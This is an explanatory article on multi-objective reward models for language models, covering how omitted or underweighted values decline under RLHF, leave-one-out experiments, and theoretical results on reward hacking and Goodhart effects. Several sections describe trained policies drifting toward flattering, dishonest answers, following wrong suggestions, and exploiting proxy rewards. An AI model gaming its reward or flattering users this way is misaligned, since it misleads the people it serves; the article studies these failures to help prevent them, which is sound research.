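# Measuring which value omissions matter most in multi-objective reward models

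## What a multi-objective reward is, and what it means to leave a value out

A multi-objective reward is a training signal for an AI system that combines separate scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. Developers of language models apply it late in training, once the model writes fluent text, to shape which answers it gives. They choose which qualities to score and how much each one counts. If they leave out a quality that people care about, training doesn't directly reward it, and it can decline while the scored qualities improve. Researchers therefore try to measure how much damage each omission does and which omissions do the most.

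### Training from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers so that it replies to requests instead of just continuing the text. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns an answer into one number. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this recipe, using comparisons on 33,000 prompts and ran the last step on 31,000.

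The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Those choices show which answer a person preferred but not why, so a reward model trained this way blends every reason people had into a single score.

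That score is a proxy reward: the thing training optimises, as opposed to what people want. Since reinforcement learning exploits any difference between the two, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy π then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close to home and a small β lets it chase reward. Optimisation pressure means how far training pushes the policy towards high proxy reward, and researchers measure it in training steps or in KL. For a quality with no score of its own, this penalty is often the only part of the objective that protects it, and it protects only whatever level the starting model had.

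### Where the dimensions come from

Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should answer accurately, refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty, be brief and keep to the company's tone. These aims often conflict. A reward that scores each aim separately has several dimensions, and developers build such rewards in three main ways.

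One way to build a multi-objective reward is to train a separate reward model for each dimension. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this for long answers to factual questions in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factuality model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer.

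Another is to give a single model several output heads. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses a Llama-3 8B network to turn a prompt and answer into a vector, and a linear layer to turn that vector into 19 ratings. Wang and colleagues fitted the layer to absolute ratings from eight datasets, including HelpSteer, by minimising squared error. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a typical objective for multi-attribute ratings. Most of the 19 ratings rose with length, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, chosen to remove its correlation with verbosity on reference data. A second small network, the gate, takes only the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to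 one. Safety can then get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and almost none on a maths problem. The gate learns the weights that best reproduce the choices in ten preference datasets, so no person sets them.

Rubrics are the newest way to build a multi-objective reward. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a prompt or task, and a judge model checks an answer against each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its five hard rules include the number of artifacts and their different cultures, and its five softer principles include clarity and style. None of the ten requires the artifacts to be real, and the closest is a principle about communicating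 "clearly and accurately". Because rubrics change from prompt to prompt, the reward can include a value for one request and omit it for the next.

### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

However the dimensions arise, reinforcement learning usually needs one number. Turning several scores into one is called scalarization, and the common form is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Paunova lists alternatives, including ranking the objectives in strict order of priority, multiplying their scores so that any single failure greatly lowers the reward, and maximising helpfulness within a hard limit on harm.

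How much a value can change the total reward depends on how often it is scored as well as on its weight. Wu and colleagues gave relevance a weight of 0.3 and factuality 0.5, but the relevance model awards +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, and the factuality model for each full sentence. In an answer with four sentences and eight parts, relevance can swing the total by 4.8 points and factuality by 4.0. A sum also discards information. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different patterns of met and missed criteria can earn the same reward. For example, an answer that meets only a five-point safety criterion earns the same reward as one that fails it but meets two style criteria worth three and two points.

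The trade-offs can be shown on a chart with relevance on the horizontal axis, completeness on the vertical axis, and a dot for each possible policy. The Pareto front is the set of dots for which no other policy does at least as well on both qualities and better on one. It falls from upper left to lower right, so more of one quality along the front means less of the other. Wu and colleagues trained three policies that differed only in the relevance weight. At weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the share of text free of relevance errors was 0.637, 0.513 and 0.425, while completeness rose from −0.231 to 0.139 and 0.241. None of the three is better than another on both qualities, so all three could lie on the front, though there may be a better policy that nobody trained.

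Setting a weight to zero moves the policy to one end of this line. It also gives the same R to policies that tie on the rewarded dimensions, even if one of them is much better on the omitted dimension. Some of the loss from an omission may therefore have been avoidable without doing worse on any rewarded dimension.

### Four ways for a value to go missing

In the simplest case, nobody labelled the quality, so the reward has no term for it. For example, ArmoRM's 19 outputs include code readability and verbosity, but none covers respect for users' autonomy, their freedom to make their own decisions. This is an omission in the strict sense, and fixing it requires new data.

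A value is underweighted when the labels exist and the reward model predicts them, but the term counts for less than people think it should, in the extreme case for almost nothing. ArmoRM, for example, has an honesty output, but the weight its gate gives honesty on a given prompt depends on whether doing so helped predict which answers people or AI judges had picked. A weight of zero produces the same reward as having no term, but a developer can fix it by changing the weight.

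The term for a value can also have a substantial weight but measure something else. Length is a familiar example. Before the correction in ArmoRM, a policy could have raised most of its ratings by writing more. Wu and colleagues' relevance model agreed with annotators 69.6% of the time, and all the mistakes in a sample of 20 involved background information, either useful context that the model marked as irrelevant or the reverse. Raising the weight on a poor proxy can make things worse because it rewards the policy more for whatever the term actually measures.

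Finally, a measure may work but cover only some of the cases. Each example in ArmoRM's merged training data has only the ratings from its own source dataset, and Wang and colleagues skip the missing ratings when they fit the model. ArmoRM's one safety output rests on a single dataset of 30,000 examples, so it extrapolates when it scores other kinds of prompt. In the question-answering study, annotators did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so false statements there were not labeled as false. Average accuracy can look fine even when the value is effectively absent from the uncovered cases.

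### The omission-cost table

To find out what a dimension contributes, researchers train the same policy again with that dimension removed from the reward and everything else unchanged. This is leave-one-out training. The omission cost is the resulting fall in some outcome measure. With several outcomes and several dimensions the costs form a table, whose entry for outcome m and removed dimension k is

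C(m, k) = score on m with the full reward − score on m without k

A positive entry is a loss. The diagonal entries, where m and k are the same quality, show the direct loss, and the other entries show side effects. Wu and colleagues ran the three removals needed for such a table, and subtracting their scores gives the table below. The last row uses ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

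| Outcome | Relevance removed | Factuality removed | Completeness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.267 | −0.200 | −0.049 |
| Factuality | 0.054 | 0.185 | 0.026 |
| Completeness | −0.476 | 0.443 | 0.143 |
| ROUGE | 5.77 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

All three diagonal entries are positive, as expected, but the side effects are less predictable. Removing the factuality reward lowered completeness three times as much as removing the completeness reward did, because the policy stopped using the source passages and gave short answers. The first three rows come from the same reward models used in training, so they show how far each reward fell and are only indirect evidence about the answers.

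*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) offers a partial explanation of such side effects. It studies cross-objective interference, in which some rewarded dimensions improve during training while another declines. It proves that over one small training step, a dimension's score rises if the current policy's answers that score high on it also tend to have high combined scores, and falls if they tend to have low ones. Under a weighted sum, dimension k contributes to the change in dimension m in proportion to k's weight times the covariance of the two scores, and removing k removes that contribution. The covariance of a score with itself is never negative, so the direct loss from removing a dimension should not be negative either. Covariance is also symmetric, so removing relevance should affect factuality in the same direction as removing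 factuality affects relevance. In the table, these two effects have opposite signs (0.054 and −0.200), although the signs match for the other two pairs. The result holds for a single step, and the covariances shift as the policy changes, so a full training run can easily break the pattern.

Keeping "everything else unchanged" also requires choosing how to treat the remaining weights. If they stay the same, the total reward shrinks relative to the KL penalty and the optimisation pressure drops a little. If the weights must sum to one, as in ArmoRM, removing one dimension raises the weights of the others.

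A ranking of omissions depends on which outcomes the experimenter measures. Someone who measured only relevance would record removing the factuality reward as an improvement of 0.200, even though the policy was inventing facts. Each omitted value therefore needs its own outcome measure, preferably one not used in training. If no reward has ever scored a value, there is nothing to remove, so the experimenter has to build a measure first, then train once with it and once without.

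Adding up each column measures the importance of that dimension only if we first decide how much a point of completeness should count. Relevance and factuality are shares of text without errors, but completeness is an open-ended score with no natural unit. If points on all three count equally, the totals for the first three rows are −0.155 for relevance, 0.428 for factuality and 0.120 for completeness. Factuality is then the most harmful dimension to drop, and dropping relevance appears to help, even though it produced answers 76% longer that copied large amounts of the source passages. If a point of completeness counts for less than about 0.37 of a point on the other two, relevance becomes the most harmful omission, as it also is when measured by ROUGE. No experiment can determine that weight, because it depends on how much one values completeness, and people can reasonably disagree about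 that.

### Three meanings of "gradual or sharp"

The harm from omitting a value can grow gradually as one variable changes but suddenly as another does. The variable might be the weight on the dimension, the optimisation pressure, or the capability of the policy.

A toy case that Lu and Jiang analyse, in which the policy chooses between two answers, makes this easy to see. Suppose one answer is honest and the other flattering, and the reward puts weight w on honesty and 1 − w on pleasing the user. Each answer scores 1 on its own quality and 0 on the other. Training then moves the policy according to

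log-odds of flattery = starting log-odds + T(1 − 2w)

where T, the number of steps times their size, stands for optimisation pressure.

If a model starts from even odds of giving a flattering or an honest answer, lowering the weight on honesty from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share of flattering answers from 45% to 55% when T = 1, and from 2% to 98% when T = 20. On a chart, the second change would look like a sudden jump. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes the general case, in which changing the weight moves the policy along the Pareto front at uneven speed, so a small change may move it a long way or hardly at all. Under convexity conditions, which a KL-penalised reward meets in the finite problems the paper analyses, the path is continuous and varying the weight reaches every point on the front. A weight sweep, meaning a series of runs that differ only in one weight, can therefore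 show an apparent jump that more closely spaced weights would fill in.

With the weight held at 0.4, flattery rises with pressure, from 55% at T = 1 to 73% at T = 5 and 98% at T = 20. Honesty falls throughout. In real training, as Lambert describes, the proxy reward often keeps rising while true quality improves for a while and then declines. Two fixed answers cannot produce that reversal, but a richer set can, because the covariance between a dimension and the combined score can change sign partway through.

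The toy case represents capability by the starting odds of a flattering answer. If honesty is left out (w = 0) and T = 8, a policy that starts with one flattering answer in a million ends with 0.3% flattering answers, and one that starts with one in a hundred ends with 97%. This captures only how readily a model finds the answer that exploits the gap, and a more capable model differs in many other ways. Model size is also an unreliable proxy for capability here. When Lu and Jiang trained for accuracy, brevity and clarity on maths problems, eight of nine existing methods gave up accuracy for the other two on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of nearly the same size, only the plain weighted sum gave up accuracy for the other two.

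## What mathematical models predict about a missing dimension

In a mathematical model, the modeller writes down both the reward and everything people care about, and can therefore calculate exactly how much harm an omission does. The answers depend on a few assumptions, some of which fit language models poorly.

### Rewarding some attributes and not others

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by L attributes that a person cares about, such as the diversity of a news feed or the well-being of its users. Their model has four parts:

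- a utility U, which rises with every attribute and stands for what the person wants;
- a proxy reward, which rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L;
- a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state s, where C also rises with every attribute, so that improving anything uses up a shared resource;
- a lower bound bᵢ, below which attribute i can't fall.

An agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy reward is as high as the constraint allows.

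Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. The proof is short. If an unrewarded attribute were still above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on a rewarded attribute and earn more proxy reward, so the process would not have converged.

Ending at the lower bound may do little harm if the bound is tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited harm. For every u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least u must be bounded, meaning that no attribute in it can increase or decrease without limit. Then for any target utility, however low, there is a lower bound low enough that fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings utility down to the target or below. If the set is unbounded for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete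 proxy, and a way of optimising it, that keeps bringing utility back up to u.

The condition fails when attributes can replace each other indefinitely at a constant rate. Suppose utility is a + b and the constraint is a + b ≤ 20. The agent can raise a by a million and lower b by a million, and utility stays at 20. The condition holds if returns diminish steadily enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition is guaranteed to hold if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and the resource needed for one more unit of an attribute never approaches zero.

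Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reach a related result without a resource constraint. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that narrowing the task by leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't produce such a proxy. If policies can use any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. So there is nearly always some change in policy that raises an incomplete reward and lowers the true reward, though this result doesn't show whether training would find it.

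### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The higher an attribute already is, the more of this limit a further increase uses. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy rewarded.

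If the lower bounds are zero and the reward counts n attributes equally, each of those attributes ends at 10/√n and the others at zero, for a total utility of 10√n. Utility is 20 with all four rewarded, 17.3 with one dropped, 14.1 with two dropped and 10 with three dropped. The first omission therefore lowers utility by 2.7, the second by 3.2 and the third by 4.1. Measuring each omission separately against a complete reward and adding up the losses would therefore underestimate the loss from omitting several values together.

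With the same numbers, training can raise utility before lowering it. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, so utility starts at 16. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. If the agent always uses the whole budget and keeps each pair equal, the proxy reward rises throughout, while utility climbs to 20 when all four attributes reach 5 and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being go to zero.

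In this example, dropping one reward always raises the other attributes, because they compete for a single budget. Qualities of text don't always compete, as the side effects in Wu and colleagues' experiment showed. When two qualities come from the same behaviour, such as consulting the source passages, rewarding one protects the other, which the model doesn't account for. The model also assumes complete optimisation, whereas developers usually stop early or apply a KL penalty. Harm is unlimited only if the lower bounds can be arbitrarily low. With bounds of zero, dropping one reward lowers the total by at most 13% of its best possible value.

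### When the loss is gradual and when it is sudden

Developers more often underweight a value than drop it entirely. Suppose three attributes keep a weight of 1 and the weight on the fourth falls. Under the squared budget, each attribute ends at a level proportional to its weight. The table gives the result when utility is the sum of the attributes and when it is their product. The product represents people who think a feed with no diversity is worthless, however good the rest is.

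| Weight on the fourth attribute | Its final level | Utility as a sum | Utility as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 19.4 | 473 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 17.9 | 110 |
| 0 | 0 | 17.3 | 0 |

If the values add up, halving the weight on one value reduces utility by only 3%. Most of the loss comes near zero, where cutting the last 0.1 of weight reduces utility about as much as cutting the first 0.5. If the values multiply, halving the weight reduces utility by 24%, and dropping the term eliminates all of it.

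If the budget is instead linear, the attributes themselves, rather than their squares, can add up to at most 20, and each unit of any attribute uses the same amount of the budget. Once the fourth weight falls below 1, even to 0.99, the highest reward comes from allocating nothing to the fourth attribute, which drops straight from 5 to 0. If utility is the sum of the attributes, it stays at 20 because the other three rise to compensate. If utility is their product, it drops from 625 to 0.

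The curvature of the Pareto front thus determines how abruptly a dimension disappears as its weight falls, and the substitutability of the values determines how much harm its loss does. A slightly curved front can behave almost like a straight line. If the budget sums the attributes after raising each to the power 1.1 instead of 2, a weight of 0.9 leaves the fourth attribute at 35% of the others' level, and a weight of 0.5 leaves it at 0.1%.

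The straight budget produces a jump because, at equal weights, every way of dividing it earns the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version. If each situation has a single best action, and still does after any small change in the reward, then such changes alter the best policy only slightly. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can switch the policy completely from one to the other. This can also help a developer when two answers tie on every rewarded dimension and differ only on an omitted one, because a tiny weight on the omitted dimension is enough to select the better answer.

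Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices random, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. If the bonus is small, the change can still be steep enough to look like a jump, as in the earlier example of the honest and flattering answers.

A trained language model may still put some effort into a quality that its reward omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this in a mathematical model adapted from the economics of employment contracts, where workers neglect the tasks their employer can't measure. A policy divides a fixed amount of effort among quality dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. A fraction λ of its behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows the designer's true weights. A dimension with true weight w and reward weight r has an effective weight of λr + (1 −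 λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if it doesn't. Wang and Huang prove that an omitted dimension never gets more effort than it would under the true weights. Every dimension still gets some effort if the first bit of effort on each has a large enough effect; otherwise, a dimension can get none.

Wang and Huang's model reproduces the table above if quality is the square root of effort, total effort is 100 and all true and reward weights are 1. A policy that is half driven by the evaluation (λ = 0.5) gives the omitted dimension an effective weight of 0.5 and reaches a utility of 19.4. At λ = 0.9, utility falls to 17.9. The harm from an omission grows smoothly with λ. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. They treat it as fixed, but more training on the reward would presumably raise it.

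A rewarded dimension can get too much effort even when its reward weight is below its true weight, contrary to their claim that it always gets too little. If three rewarded dimensions have reward weights of 0.9, all true weights are 1 and λ is 0.5, each of the three gets 30.5 units of effort instead of the ideal 25, because the omitted fourth dimension is underweighted even more. Whether a value is effectively underweighted depends on its weight relative to the others.

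### Limiting impact and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete reward can still increase utility if the designer limits side effects or keeps updating the reward. Their proofs assume that utility is concave (no increasing returns) and costs are convex.

If the agent holds every unrewarded attribute at its starting level, any rise in a suitably chosen proxy raises utility by the same amount. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the attributes, and it can rule out improvement. For example, when diversity and well-being start at 7, holding them there uses 98 of the 100 units of budget, so revenue and engagement quality stay at 1 and utility stays at 16. The KL penalty in RLHF is similar but cruder. It discourages every change in proportion to how unlikely the new answers were under the starting model, regardless of which attributes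 the change affects.

Alternatively, the designer can check the state at regular intervals and each time reward the J most sensitive attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this raises utility if the agent's moves are small enough and it lowers unrewarded attributes only where this helps the rewarded ones. The method fails if the agent would destroy an unrewarded attribute for a negligible gain, and the designer's best response is then to switch the agent off immediately. If the two ideas are combined, so that the designer repeatedly rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes and the agent holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

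One way to rank omissions is by sensitivity, which is how much utility another unit of resource would add in the current state. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the scarcest attribute matters most. Omitting diversity is safer than omitting revenue when diversity is at 7 and revenue is at 1, but the ranking reverses once diversity falls below revenue. A ranking made before training can therefore be out of date by the end. To update it, the designer has to measure the unrewarded attributes, which were often left out because they are hard to measure.

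### Which way an omitted dimension moves first

The covariance law of Lu and Jiang doesn't need a shared budget. To derive it, let p(y) be the probability of answer y, s(y) its combined reward and η the size of the step. The policy that gains the most reward for a given KL cost is

p_new(y) = p(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For a small step, exp(η s) is about 1 + ηs and Z is about 1 + ηE[s], which gives

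p_new(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − E[s])]

An answer gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses probability if it scores below. Multiplying both sides by any quality u(y) and adding up over all answers gives the change in the average of u:

E_new[u] − E[u] ≈ η · Cov(u, s)

Lu and Jiang apply this to rewarded dimensions, but nothing in the derivation requires u to be part of s. For an omitted dimension and a weighted sum of rewards, the change is

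η · [w₁Cov(u, r₁) + w₂Cov(u, r₂) + …]

with each covariance averaged over prompts. At first order, then, an omitted value rises or falls with its covariance with the rewards that remain.

Suppose no reward covers admitting uncertainty, and that among the policy's current answers this quality has a covariance of +0.3 with accuracy and −0.4 with brevity, because caveats add length. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity, the weighted sum of the covariances is 0.18 − 0.16 = +0.02, and admissions of uncertainty become slightly more common. With equal weights of 0.5, the sum is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, and they become rarer. The sign changes when accuracy's weight is about 0.57. A developer who rebalances two rewards can therefore start to reduce a third quality that neither reward measures. The developer can detect this before training with only a sample of answers and a way to score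 the omitted quality.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an exact counterpart from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait's average. They replace the reward with the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The covariance of that ratio with a trait equals the change in the trait's average, for a step of any size, as long as the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer.

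The equation was tested by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, changing the suggestion had almost no effect. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over training was within 0.033 of the measured change. The reward omitted resistance to bad suggestions, and training nearly eliminated that resistance when following suggestions was a good way to earn reward.

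### Why the first step does not give the endpoint

The Price equation needs the probabilities after each step, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way of accounting for changes and not of forecasting them. Lu and Jiang's law can forecast, but only one small step. The earlier case of an honest and a flattering answer shows how far off a longer forecast can be. If p is the probability of the answer that is worse on u, then

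Cov(u, s) = p(1 − p) · (u_good − u_bad) · (s_good − s_bad)

With honesty unrewarded and flattery starting at 1%, the covariance is −0.0099. After eight units of training (steps multiplied by step size), flattery reaches 97% and honesty has fallen by 0.96. If honesty had kept falling at its initial rate, it would have fallen by only 0.08. The covariance starts close to zero only because the flattering answer is rare at first.

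With three possible answers, an omitted value can even improve at first and then decline. Suppose a poor answer receives a reward of 0, an honest answer 1 and a flattering, dishonest answer 2, with starting shares of 70%, 29% and 1%. Honesty isn't rewarded directly, but its covariance with the reward is +0.20, so it improves at first. The honest answer's share reaches 63% after two units of training, then falls to 16% after five and 1% after eight. Its share grows as long as its reward is above average, but the average passes 1 as the flattering answer spreads. Someone who measured the covariance at the start, or stopped training after two units, would conclude that leaving honesty out was harmless.

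A trait can also stop changing while training continues. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base as they trained it on maths problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell, but they levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates while accuracy kept improving. Lu and Jiang note that their law can't explain why the same training lowered some models' accuracy but not others'. In their separate analysis, training can stall near solutions that favour the easier objectives when the model gives little probability to the best answer.

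### Small reward errors with large effects

A reward function can include the right goal and still lead to very bad behavior if it also gives some credit for an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can move to the goal state, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states, while the worst stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step.

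Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. One round takes 102 steps on average and earns a true reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal and so gives it a reward of +2 instead of −1, an error of 3 points on a scale that runs to 100. Going round then earns 1 point of proxy reward per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 2, so a policy that maximises the proxy stays there and gets the worst possible true result.

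Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between immediate reward and long-run value has this effect in their example, if M is large enough and ε small enough. They explain how the confusion can arise when a reward is learned from comparisons. People choose between short stretches of behaviour partly by where each seems to lead, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what has already happened. If people choose this way, the reward learned from unlimited comparisons of single steps equals long-run value plus a constant.

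Their theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever states with high reward are hard to revisit and states with low reward but good prospects are easy to stay in. A chatbot that writes one answer and stops can't stay in a promising state, so the result is more relevant to agents that work for long periods. The result also shows that a reward model's average error, or its rate of agreement with annotators, doesn't bound the harm from optimising it.

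### Extreme scores and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. It proves that the KL penalty can fail to contain the error when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

The policy can raise its average proxy reward by earning an enormous score on very few answers. Suppose it gives a probability of 5/t to answers with a proxy reward above t, which adds at least 5 to the average. If such answers originally had a probability of 1/t², a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.038 when t is 1,000 and 0.00007 when t is a million. The policy can therefore gain the 5 points with almost no divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. If the original probability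 was e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence stays at about 5 for both values of t.

In the heavy-tailed case, some policies can therefore reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the starting model, because nearly all their answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. This failure can't occur when the reward is bounded, as rubric scores and 1-to-5 ratings are, even if the reward omits a dimension.

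They also prove that if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises utility without limit. This result doesn't cover omissions in general. Suppose people want accuracy plus honesty and the reward measures only accuracy. Utility V is then accuracy plus honesty, and the error X is minus honesty. If accuracy and honesty vary independently, V and X are negatively correlated, so the result's independence assumption fails.

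To test whether reward errors are light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Scores on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. A search for inputs that the Starling model scored highly found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

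### Capability and catastrophe

More capable agents can reach more unusual outcomes, including ones the designer never thought to rule out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a reward safe for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. They argue that skilfully maximising an arbitrary reward is much worse than acting without any information, which is useless but mostly harmless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two baselines.

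They prove that the information the proxy must contain about the true reward is at least the product of two factors. The first grows as the result of maximising an arbitrary reward gets closer to zero. The second is one divided by the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. This factor appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and so must list many acceptable ones.

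The bound depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose true rewards run from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-reward baseline is 0.01 and the greatest chance is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is expensive but feasible. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers, with terabytes needed to specify one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes to list.

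The main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so if we learn that one outcome is bad, we learn nothing about a nearly identical one. A relaxed version groups outcomes that share a reward, but the groups are still independent of one another. Reward models depend on the fact that human judgements do generalise, and the main dispute is over how well they generalise to outcomes unlike the training data.

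A companion theorem concerns limits on capability. If the harmless policies differ in how well they perform, then however little information the designer provides, optimising some proxy at some level of pressure beats acting without information. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level, which could be very low.

Wang and Huang argue that agents that use tools may have more missing dimensions. They assume that each tool adds at least one quality to evaluate and that a fixed share of pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. With one quality per tool and one more for half of all pairs, 10 tools add about 32 dimensions and 100 tools add about 2,575. Evaluators who can run three checks per tool would cover almost all of the dimensions for 10 tools but 12% for 100. Under these assumptions, the number of omissions grows as the agent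 gains tools, though the harm also depends on how much each new dimension matters and whether existing rewards already protect it.

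## Experiments that remove one reward and train again

Leave-one-out training is the most direct test of an omission, since any difference beyond chance between the runs with and without a reward comes from removing it. Each reward tested needs its own training run, so researchers tend to use small models and few rewards.

### Relevance, factuality and completeness

The clearest example is a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues. They started with T5-large, which has 770 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 example answers and gave it the source passages with every question. They trained three reward models on about 2,800 annotated answers, then ran reinforcement learning with all three rewards and with each one removed in turn. The scores below average three runs on 500 questions kept out of training.

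| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

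Subtracting each of the last three rows from the row for all three rewards gives the drops from omission reported earlier. The top row also shows whether the policy ended up worse than before training or only improved less. Each direct drop can be split into any decline from before training and the improvement that was missed.

| Reward removed | Direct omission cost | Improvement forgone | Fall below the starting model |
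|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.267 | 0.002 | 0.265 |
| Factuality | 0.185 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Completeness | 0.143 | 0.143 | none |

Completeness still rose by 0.058 without its own reward. Factuality fell below its starting level, and relevance fell to less than half of its starting level despite the KL penalty.

Training with all three rewards raised relevance by only 0.002, but the relevance reward also limited how much the policy could raise the completeness reward by copying more of the passages. Comparing the model before and after training can't reveal this effect, so a developer who relied on that comparison might conclude that the relevance reward did nothing and drop it.

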